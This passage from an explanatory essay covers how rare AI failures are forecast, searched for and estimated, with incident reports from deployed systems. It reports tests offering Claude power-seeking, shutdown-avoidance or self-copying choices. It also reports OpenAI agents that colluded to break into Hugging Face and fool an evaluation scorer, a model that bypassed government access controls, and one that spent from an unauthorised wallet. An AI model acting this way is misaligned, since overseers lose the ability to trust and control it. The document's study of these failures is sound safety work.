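In a second experiment, on misaligned choices, the team generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that adapt a model to a particular job. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

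The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 harmful prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful prompts above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.1 | 4.1 |

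The line does better in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. The forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that percentage covers the same forecasts as the 1.7 average, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of those misses must involve tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate, and those from about 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

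For safety, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The line underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The probability of one fixed sentence is a crude measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 full replies to each prompt and checking them for a key term. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest prompt would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

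Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, highlights the average error in the forecast probability of the worst misaligned choice, which was 0.05 for the line and 0.12 for the bell curve. But those averages include questions on which some system prompt in the test had already made the misaligned answer more likely than not. Developers mainly need forecasts for the other questions, where the line had only a small advantage, with an average error of 0.14 against 0.18 for the bell curve.

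Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and always drew the test and the simulated deployment from the same distribution of prompts. The summary compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a thermocline, a layer in which the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above it don't reveal it.

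### A kind of input that the test lacks

Suppose scores rise by 1 for each tenfold drop in frequency, and one input in 1,000 scores 2 or more. Then one input in 10,000 should score 3 or more, one in 100,000 should score 4 or more, and one in a million should score 5 or more. If the model fails at a score of 6 or more, it should fail about once in ten million uses. A developer who expects a million uses would have about a 10% chance of seeing any failure.

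Now suppose a different kind of input also occurs once in 100,000 uses and always scores 8. A test of 1,000 cases has a 1% chance of containing one, so the line will almost certainly not change. A million uses will contain about ten, and the model will fail on all of them. The line puts a score of 8 at once in a billion uses, so the forecast understates the frequency of such scores by a factor of 10,000.

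The forecast is also wrong if the test contains one of these inputs. Its score of 8 becomes one of the ten points that determine the line, and the line tilts so far that the forecast for one in a million rises from 5 to about 32, when the correct value is 8. Anyone who looked at the plot would notice the stray point immediately and could investigate that input, which would be more useful than either forecast.

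### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse mathematically how such forecasts go wrong. They split the error into parts:

forecast − actual highest score = noise + curvature − missing inputs + remainder

The noise comes from chance differences in which inputs end up in the test and in the deployment. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how fast the model's scores rise in the tail. With ten points, noise makes the forecast too high on average, because i / (m + 1) is a slightly biased estimate of rarity on a logarithmic scale. The formula gives the highest of 1,000 scores a rarity of one in 1,001, but its average rarity on that scale is about one in 1,780. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that about two-thirds of their forecasts of the highest risk were too high.

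The curvature term is the error that arises because the tail isn't straight. The line overshoots if scores level off as inputs get rarer, and undershoots if they rise faster and faster. A larger test may reduce this error for some distributions, but for others it persists however large the test is.

The missing-inputs term covers cases like the input that scores 8, which appears in deployment but not in the test. It can only make the forecast too low. In the example above, it accounts for the whole 3-point gap between the forecast of 5 and the actual 8.

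Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 real English prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 prompts, and they repeated every set-up with 200 random samples.

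All eleven forecasts were too low for at least some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. The error did not rise or fall steadily with model size. In the Gemma family, it was a factor of 55 for the smallest model, 5 for the next smallest and 246 for the largest.

These figures are worse than those of Jones and colleagues for at least three reasons. The test was very small, with only 44 prompts, and the range of 5 to 246 uses each model's worst deployment size. The prompts also came from many different users, whereas Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for a substance from the same instructions, which probably made unusual kinds of prompt less likely.

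The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test. In a separate analysis of a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest score among ten times as many prompts as they had tested. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, those from 5,000 were nearly right, and those from 25,000 were too high. They suspect that the scores approach an upper limit, while the line keeps rising past it. A developer therefore can't correct the forecasts by adding a constant safety margin.

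### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test and a large simulated deployment. They fit the line to the small test, measure how badly it predicts the highest deployment scores, and adjust the model's parameters to reduce that error.

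A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In an early version of the experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a harmful reply rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore applies only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

In the main language experiment, a small Qwen3 model was instructed never to reveal a password, and the prompts were attempts to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, averaged over ten training runs. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before training and about 1.8 afterwards.

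Training that only minimised the risk lowered the highest leak probability about as much, by around 40 orders of magnitude, but reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of less than 6. In this experiment, making the model safer was not enough to make its remaining risk easy to forecast.

In the second experiment, an agent moved through a small grid and had to avoid traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training to maximise the agent's reward reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method had an advantage only when Schwarzer and Niekum also corrected the forecasts afterwards, which raised the factors to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

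In Schwarzer and Niekum's first training runs on the toxic WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved in all twelve runs, and the probability of an offensive first word fell enormously. But when the researchers gave ordinary prompts to three of the trained models, none produced a usable reply, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. The safeguard meant to keep the models' behaviour normal had checked the wrong token. The risk score covered only the first token of the reply, so it improved even though the models had collapsed. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

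A gentler version of the training, with the safeguard in the right place, reduced the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2, and so the error itself by a factor of 1.8. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The evidence comes from mostly artificial tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Each risk score covered either a single token or the result of a short game, not a long conversation. The training requires a large set of inputs that already contains the rare kinds. Training on password attacks can teach a model to handle them so that a later test without any attacks gives a good forecast, but it can't prepare the model for a kind of input that nobody thought to include.

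### Forecasting hard questions from easy ones

Wang tried a different kind of extrapolation with ERRORQUAKE, the test of factual questions that grades errors by severity. Before looking at the results, Wang predicted that one could forecast how many severe errors each model would make on the two hardest levels of questions from its errors on the two easiest. The forecast used the slope b, which describes how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises.

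Wang's criterion for success was that the forecasts for at least 65% of the models be within a factor of 1.5 of the actual count. Only 4 of the 21 forecasts (19%) were that close, and the other 17 were all too low. The forecasts gave a rough idea of which models would make a larger number of severe errors, but their rank correlation with the actual counts was 0.44, below the target of 0.75.

Wang's explanation is that harder questions raise the number of errors at every level of severity. The average slope was almost the same for easy questions (0.92) and hard ones (0.96), so the tail had about the same shape but was higher for hard questions. Results on easy questions don't show how much higher it will be. The slopes of individual models typically shifted by about 0.2 in either direction, and a shift of that size changes the predicted count by a factor of about 2.5 over two points of severity.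 But shifts in both directions should have made some forecasts too high, and none were.

If Wang is right, a fairly small sample of hard questions could improve the forecasts a lot, because it would only have to measure the height of the tail. This approach requires knowing in advance that deployment will include harder questions, and roughly which ones.

### Collapses with a separate cause

Extrapolation can work for a collapse that develops gradually. Some replies repeat themselves a little, fewer do so a lot, and a few may never stop. If the same weakness causes all of these, moderately repetitive replies can help estimate how often endless ones occur. A tester could use the repetition measure of Eshra and colleagues as a risk score and check whether its highest values fall on a line.

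The forecast fails if the collapse has a separate cause, such as a software fault that affects only one unusual sequence of characters. Inputs without that sequence may all get low scores, even if they seem close to the input that triggers the fault. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can succeed when scores on those inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

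Running the same prompts repeatedly can reveal a collapse that occurs at random, but not one that occurs only on prompts outside the test. Extrapolating from the risk scores doesn't help in either case. If every prompt is equally likely to cause a collapse, the scores are all the same and have no tail to extrapolate. If only a few prompts cause it and the test contains none of them, every tested prompt has a collapse probability of zero, and therefore no finite risk score to fit a line to.

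The line can still help a tester judge a strange result after it appears. In the worked example, the highest of 1,000 scores should be around 2. It would reach 3 or more by chance in about 10% of tests, 4 or more in about 1%, and 8 or more in only one test in a million. A score of 3 would therefore be unremarkable, but a score of 8 would be strong evidence that the input differs in kind from the others, provided the tail really is straight.

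The same check could in principle show whether Qwen3-235B's divergent dialogue was a "black swan" or just the worst of its ordinary dialogues. But the Echo-N1 report doesn't give the final distance for each dialogue, and with only thirty dialogues, the ten highest scores would be a third of the sample, too large a share to count as a tail.

Another approach, importance sampling, makes rare failures more common in the test and then corrects the estimate to account for this. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) both apply it to language models. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer extrapolation because deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous.

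The rule of three gives a rough idea of how many inputs an extrapolated forecast may not cover. If a particular kind of input never appears in a test of 1,000 randomly chosen cases, it could still make up as much as 0.3% of all inputs. In a million uses, that would be up to 3,000 inputs to which the fitted line may not apply.

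## Searching for the worst case on purpose

Random tests can miss rare kinds of input, so evaluators often search for inputs that make the model fail. They write prompts that seem likely to cause trouble, or have a program try many variations and pursue the most promising ones. AI developers call this red-teaming.

A search can take minutes to find a failure that random testing would take days to reach, but it shows only that the failure can happen. If a red team makes a model collapse in 40 of 100 attempts, the 40% rate applies only to the red team's prompts. Ordinary users might see the same collapse once in a thousand conversations or once in a billion. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, because a better search might have found a failure.

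### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

When failures are rare, a search program has few examples to learn from. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) used versions of the agent from earlier in its training, which fail much more often, to learn which situations are risky.

One of their two agents drove a simulated racing car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if it fell over. Neither was a language model. Each run began with a random track shape or initial body pose. The team used records from the agents' training to teach a small neural network to predict the chance of failure from this starting condition and the agent's stage of training.

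To search for a failure, their program draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. Predicting the risk takes much less computation than running the agent. The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind.

| Cost of finding one failure | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
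| Runs, directed search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time, directed search, including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

With a failure rate of one in 110,000 runs, the humanoid agent has a 37% chance of getting through a random test of 110,000 runs without failing. The chance is 14% for 220,000 runs and 6.5% for 300,000. Training the agent took fewer than 300,000 runs, so even a test with more runs than training could miss the failures.

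Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions on which the agent had failed during training. For the humanoid, this method typically took about 10,000 runs to find a failure. It found none for one of the five agents, so the team used random testing instead. An agent can learn to handle the poses it has practised and still fail on others.

The predictor works only if earlier, weaker versions of the agent fail in the same kinds of situations as the finished agent. Their failures can't reveal a weakness that only the finished agent has.

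The Echo-N1 team could have tried something similar by running cheaper models on all its profiles and then testing Qwen3-235B on the cases they handled worst. Qwen3-235B failed only one of the thirty cases, and it was one of the two that Kimi K2, Echo-N1, Doubao and Qwen3-32B all failed. Those four models' results would have narrowed the search from thirty cases to two, although a single success could be luck.

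### Recovering the rate by reweighting

To recover the ordinary failure rate from a lopsided test with extra risky inputs, importance sampling gives each failure a weight:

weight = probability of the input in use / probability of the input in the test

estimated rate = total weight of the failed runs / number of runs

Suppose 1% of inputs are risky, and the model fails on 2% of those and never on the rest. The true failure rate is 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000, so a random test of 1,000 runs has an 82% chance of showing no failures. If the tester makes half of the 1,000 inputs risky, the model should fail about ten times. Risky inputs are 50 times as common in this test as in use, so the tester weights each failure by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. With ten failures, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which matches the true rate.

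The estimate becomes unreliable if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the model also fails on one in 10,000 of the inputs that seemed safe, which raises the true rate to about 0.0003. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 safe-looking runs fails, which leaves the estimate near 0.0002, a third too low. If one fails, its weight is 0.99 / 0.5 = 1.98, and the estimate jumps to about 0.0022, about seven times the true rate. The estimates are correct only on average over many tests. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many failures.

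Uesato and colleagues used their predictor to choose the lopsided sample. They drew starting conditions at random and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a 1% predicted risk was therefore a tenth as likely to be kept as one with a 100% predicted risk. They proved that this rule gives the most precise estimate if the predictions are right.

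The driving test needed 750 runs instead of 11,000 to come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time, and the humanoid test needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than the reductions in finding one failure, because a search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The method also helped to choose between agents that had not failed in random testing. The team compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so a tester would have had to pick one of those at random. The reweighted estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have chosen. Picking the most recent version would have been a poor substitute, because reliability did not improve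 steadily during training.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

Importance sampling still requires the tester to find some failures. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, has looked for methods that don't. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) treats a red team as a process that generates inputs. The aim is to use the model's internal workings to estimate the probability that this process will produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never produced one.

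For example, suppose an output is catastrophic only if twenty internal features are all strongly active at once, and each is active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all twenty are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody could find such an input by sampling, but a tester can estimate its probability by measuring how often each feature is active on a few thousand ordinary inputs. This estimate could be very wrong if the features are not independent. If all twenty always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a hundred.

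Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, also of the Center, compared the two approaches in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token to follow a piece of random text. Its true probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples for each combination of model and type of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

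The importance sampling methods adjusted the input text to make the target token more likely. The main alternative was to record the model's internal activations on random inputs, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combine parts from different inputs. Combining 65,536 records this way can produce about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would make the model choose the target token.

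Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that search can't work for every model. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code, finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible. The probability of getting that code is still easy to estimate, because the codes behave like random numbers.

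According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero, while methods that treat uncorrelated activations as independent tend to give estimates that are too high. For a safety test, a false zero is a worse error than an overestimate.

The Center has since turned to simpler networks with random parameters. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes the Center's working conjecture that if random sampling can estimate some quantity, a method based on the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Even if the conjecture is true, someone would still have to find such a method for large language models.

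### Making a model worse in order to measure it

A language model can fail rarely even on a single fixed prompt, because it normally picks its words partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports a test of five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful reply. Qwen2.5 7B looked equally safe in the single-reply test, also at 1.6%, but its figure after repeated sampling was 64%.

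False alarms could inflate these higher figures. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 replies, it would flag at least one reply to about 63% of requests even if every reply were harmless.

To sample fewer replies, researchers altered each model's internal activations to make it less safe, then sampled from the altered version. They weighted each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

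Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied mistakes that developers had tried to train out of a model. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret values safely. It fails if it writes a plain comparison, because the time this takes to run can leak information about the secret. Such failures are too rare to measure cheaply, so the researchers reversed the effect of the training and then pushed further in the same direction. For each possible next token, they calculate

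log p = log p(original) + α × (log p(original) − log p(trained)) + constant

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make the unwanted code more common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The token probabilities in those failed runs also show how quickly the failure rate changes with α, so the researchers can draw a line back to α = −1 and read off the rate for the trained model.

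Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With around 1,000 labelled runs, the method worked for failure rates as low as about one in 100,000. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same failures by importance sampling. This was more accurate for short expressions, which can fail in only one way. For longer functions, which can fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model didn't always reproduce every way of failing, another case of under-coverage.

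*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. It starts many replies, pauses at intervals, and shifts computation towards the unfinished replies whose internal signals suggest they are closest to failure. In methods of this kind, when an unfinished reply is split into four copies, each copy gets a quarter of the original's weight, which keeps the final estimate correct on average. This could suit a collapse that develops gradually, if its early signs are detectable.

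Reweighting whole dialogues is harder, because the weights from each turn multiply. If two 45-turn dialogues from an altered model have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 per turn, their final weights differ by a factor of (0.6 / 0.4)⁴⁵, or about 84 million. One dialogue could then determine almost the whole estimate. To avoid this, the altered model would have to stay very close to the original, or differ from it for only a few turns.

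### Bounds for a defined set of conversations

Another approach is to define a demanding set of conversations and measure the failure rate within it. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) do this in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* with a method called C3LLM. They studied 68 scenarios in which a user seeks dangerous help, 28 involving chemical or biological harm and 40 involving cybercrime. For each scenario, they collected 100 related questions and linked those with similar meanings. A conversation is a sequence of these questions, and a fixed rule assigns a probability to every possible sequence.

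The team drew 50 conversations at random under each rule and had GPT-4o judge whether any of the model's replies was catastrophic. The team then computed an exact 95% confidence interval for the rate of catastrophic conversations. The table gives the median intervals for two of the six models in the cybercrime scenarios.

| How the questions are chosen | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
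| Independently, some with text added to weaken refusals | 2.8% to 20.5% | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| As a series of related questions | 12.3% to 37.1% | 47.2% to 75.3% |
| As a related series that ends close to the harmful goal | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |
| As a series that adapts to refusals | 19.5% to 46.7% | 54.3% to 81.3% |

Each interval applies only to the rule that generated the conversations. Of the four rules, choosing questions independently gave DeepSeek-R1 its highest rate and Claude Sonnet 4 its lowest. A tester who used only that rule would have judged Claude much safer than the other rules suggest. None of the intervals shows how often ordinary users receive catastrophic replies, because all four rules imitate someone seeking dangerous information.

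Fifty conversations are enough here because failures are common under these rules. The same number would reveal little about a rare failure, since the interval runs from 0 to 7.1% even when none of the 50 conversations contains a catastrophic reply. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit from this calculation is always zero when the sample contains no harmful replies, so it can't reveal a small but real risk.

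The intervals also account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by GPT-4o as the judge. Even if GPT-4o made no mistakes, about 80 of the 1,632 intervals (68 scenarios × four rules × six models) could miss the true rate. The medians are therefore more trustworthy than the result for any single scenario.

### Whether users would ever produce these inputs

Directed search can turn up contrived inputs, and a developer might reasonably care less about failures that occur only on strings of random symbols. This objection applies to Wu and Hilton's experiment, where most inputs were jumbled tokens that nobody would type. It is weaker for attacks, because some users search for harmful inputs and may spend more effort than the testers did.

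Uesato and colleagues avoided the problem by limiting the search to starting conditions from the agent's normal range. The humanoid poses came from recordings of another agent that had stayed on its feet, so it was possible to recover from all of them. Random testing would eventually have found the same kinds of failure.

The best evidence that language models fail rarely on ordinary inputs comes from school mathematics. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) took standard word problems and produced about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. They counted a failure only when the most common of several answers was wrong, which filters out random slips.

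The remaining failures clustered on a few unremarkable values that a user could easily type. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about making coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio of sugar to water ended in 1, which led the model to make a needless unit conversion.

Kim and colleagues' search begins by treating all values equally, then repeatedly shifts towards those that appear in failures. Combined with importance sampling, this reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. On one problem, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B failed 0.061% of the time, about 2.4 times as often. An ordinary benchmark would hardly distinguish them, because both were more than 99.9% accurate.

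This search needs at least one failure to start from, and the team left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the same technique for their humanoid agent because the agent failed too rarely.

Small changes in wording can matter too. The researchers who sampled 10,000 replies per request also had Grok 3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 natural ways, without trying to trick the models. The estimated chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19%. Because the requests were harmful to begin with, this doesn't show that innocent questions carry a similar risk.

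Reweighting deals with contrived inputs if the tester knows how common each input is, because an input that almost never occurs in use gets almost no weight. Nobody knows the probability of every message that users might send, but the method of Uesato and colleagues requires only a way to draw ordinary inputs at random. A developer with a large collection of real conversations, such as the 1.3 million that OpenAI replayed, could use a predictor to pick out the risky ones, test the model on those and reweight the results. The estimate would still leave out any kind of conversation missing from the collection.

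## Extreme failures in deployed systems

A popular chatbot has more conversations in a day than most tests include in total, so if a model occasionally fails in an extreme way, its users will probably see it. Some users of Google's Gemini saw such failures in the summer of 2025.

### Gemini's self-denigrating loops

*Incident 1173* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, covers user reports from June to early August 2025 in which Gemini kept repeating statements such as "I am a failure". In one case that PC Gamer (2025) describes, Gemini expressed cautious optimism about fixing a coding bug, failed repeatedly, and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes. It then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

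This was a collapse in the strict sense. If each word counts as one token, the 86 repetitions alone score above 0.9999 out of 1 on Eshra and colleagues' repetition measure.

A loop like this mostly wastes the user's time. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* (2025) mentions a more destructive case from June, in which Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted and then deleted all the code files it had created. This is probably the closest public case to a failure that is both disordered and damaging, although the deleted files were Gemini's own work.

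Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, blamed an "infinite looping bug". According to Ars Technica's *Google Gemini struggles to write code*, a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that updates had partly fixed it. That figure is only an upper limit, consistent with one request in 150 or one in ten million, and it may include loops without any self-reproach. Neither statement explains the cause. Language models tend to continue a pattern that already fills the conversation, which could explain why a loop keeps going but not why it starts.

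Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, came first in the Echo-N1 test and had no runaway dialogues. This is consistent with the users' reports, because even if loops had affected 1% of conversations, a test of thirty dialogues would have had a 74% chance of containing none.

### Corrupted replies from Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. All three were in the software that runs the model, and the model itself had not changed.

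The most obviously garbled replies came from a configuration error on 25 August. Some servers began to give high probabilities to tokens that did not fit the context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters. It did not say what share of replies the error corrupted.

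Another fault sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on what the computer had done just before and whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools. An engineer who reran a suspect prompt with those tools on might therefore have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic reversed the change that led to this fault too, and replaced a fast approximate calculation with an exact one.

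Anthropic gave detailed figures only for the third fault, which sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. On Google's cloud service, the share stayed below 0.0004%, so a tester who used Claude there would almost certainly have missed the fault.

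About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. A low error rate per request can affect many people when each of them makes many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error. The actual requests were not independent, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so bad replies clustered in particular conversations while other users saw nothing unusual.

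Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems that users were reporting. One reason, according to the company, is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token need not spoil the final answer. Such recoveries can keep average scores high, and they also suggest that most of these failures were too brief to count as collapses. Privacy rules also slowed the investigation because engineers could not freely read the affected conversations. Anthropic introduced these faults after release, so earlier tests could not have caught them. It now plans to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

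### Conversations that get worse as they get longer

Some failures develop over many messages. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations because parts of the safety training may degrade. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes an exchange that drew one user into delusion.

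These cases resemble Qwen3-235B's divergent dialogue more than Gemini's loops do, because they involve long conversations with vulnerable people. But a chatbot can encourage a delusion in fluent, well-organised prose, which would not count as a collapse.

OpenAI reported on its repairs two months later in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real use by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It did not publish the rates behind those percentages, and a reduction of about 70% could mean a fall from 10% to 3% or from one in 100,000 to one in 330,000.

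In OpenAI's tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, the new version behaved as intended 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. In long, difficult conversations, its reliability was over 95%. OpenAI chose these cases because they were likely to cause failures, so these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. What counts as a failure is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

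OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, but the company added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025, so earlier releases had gone out without those checks. In 2026, OpenAI described a further fix that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

### Severe incidents without disorder

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. This was one of the most serious incidents OpenAI disclosed that year, none of which involved a collapse. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that was running with reduced safeguards and that the company never meant to release. The company says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its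 products, so this was not a failure of a widely used system.

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Their behaviour stayed coherent as they divided up the work and assigned tasks to one another, mainly to learn how to fool the evaluation's automated scorer.

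The incident also shows that a failure rate per run can be misleading. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% joined the attack. But the agents influenced one another through a shared message board, so their chances of joining were not independent. A test that ran the same agents one at a time might have found nothing similar.

The trouble was also concentrated in tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved before the incident. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents involved had usually received an unintentionally impossible task.

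The break-in was one of many incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counts 19 on the company's disclosure page by mid-October, most of them from May or June. In one, an internal model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases, the model's written reasoning included the question of whether the action was acceptable before the model went ahead. OpenAI has since blocked access to the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of those runs.

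### The arithmetic of scale

Suppose one conversation in a million ends in a severe failure, and a service handles a hundred million conversations a day. Then

failures per day = 100,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 100

The table compares this with what a tester or a single user would notice, assuming that failures are independent.

| Failure rate | Failures per day in 100 million conversations | Chance that a test of 1,000 conversations contains one | Chance that a user with ten conversations a day has one in a year |
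|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.5% | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.001% | 0.004% |

With a failure rate of one in a million, the service would still fail more than 36,000 times a year, although almost every user could truthfully call it reliable. Alarming screenshots can therefore appear regularly even when the failure rate is very low.

The largest services are bigger than this example. CTV News reports that OpenAI has more than a billion active users, and *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, compiled by the marketing company Superlines, puts ChatGPT's traffic at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. OpenAI's replay method can detect behaviour that occurs as rarely as once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, behaviour that rare would occur 12,500 times a day.

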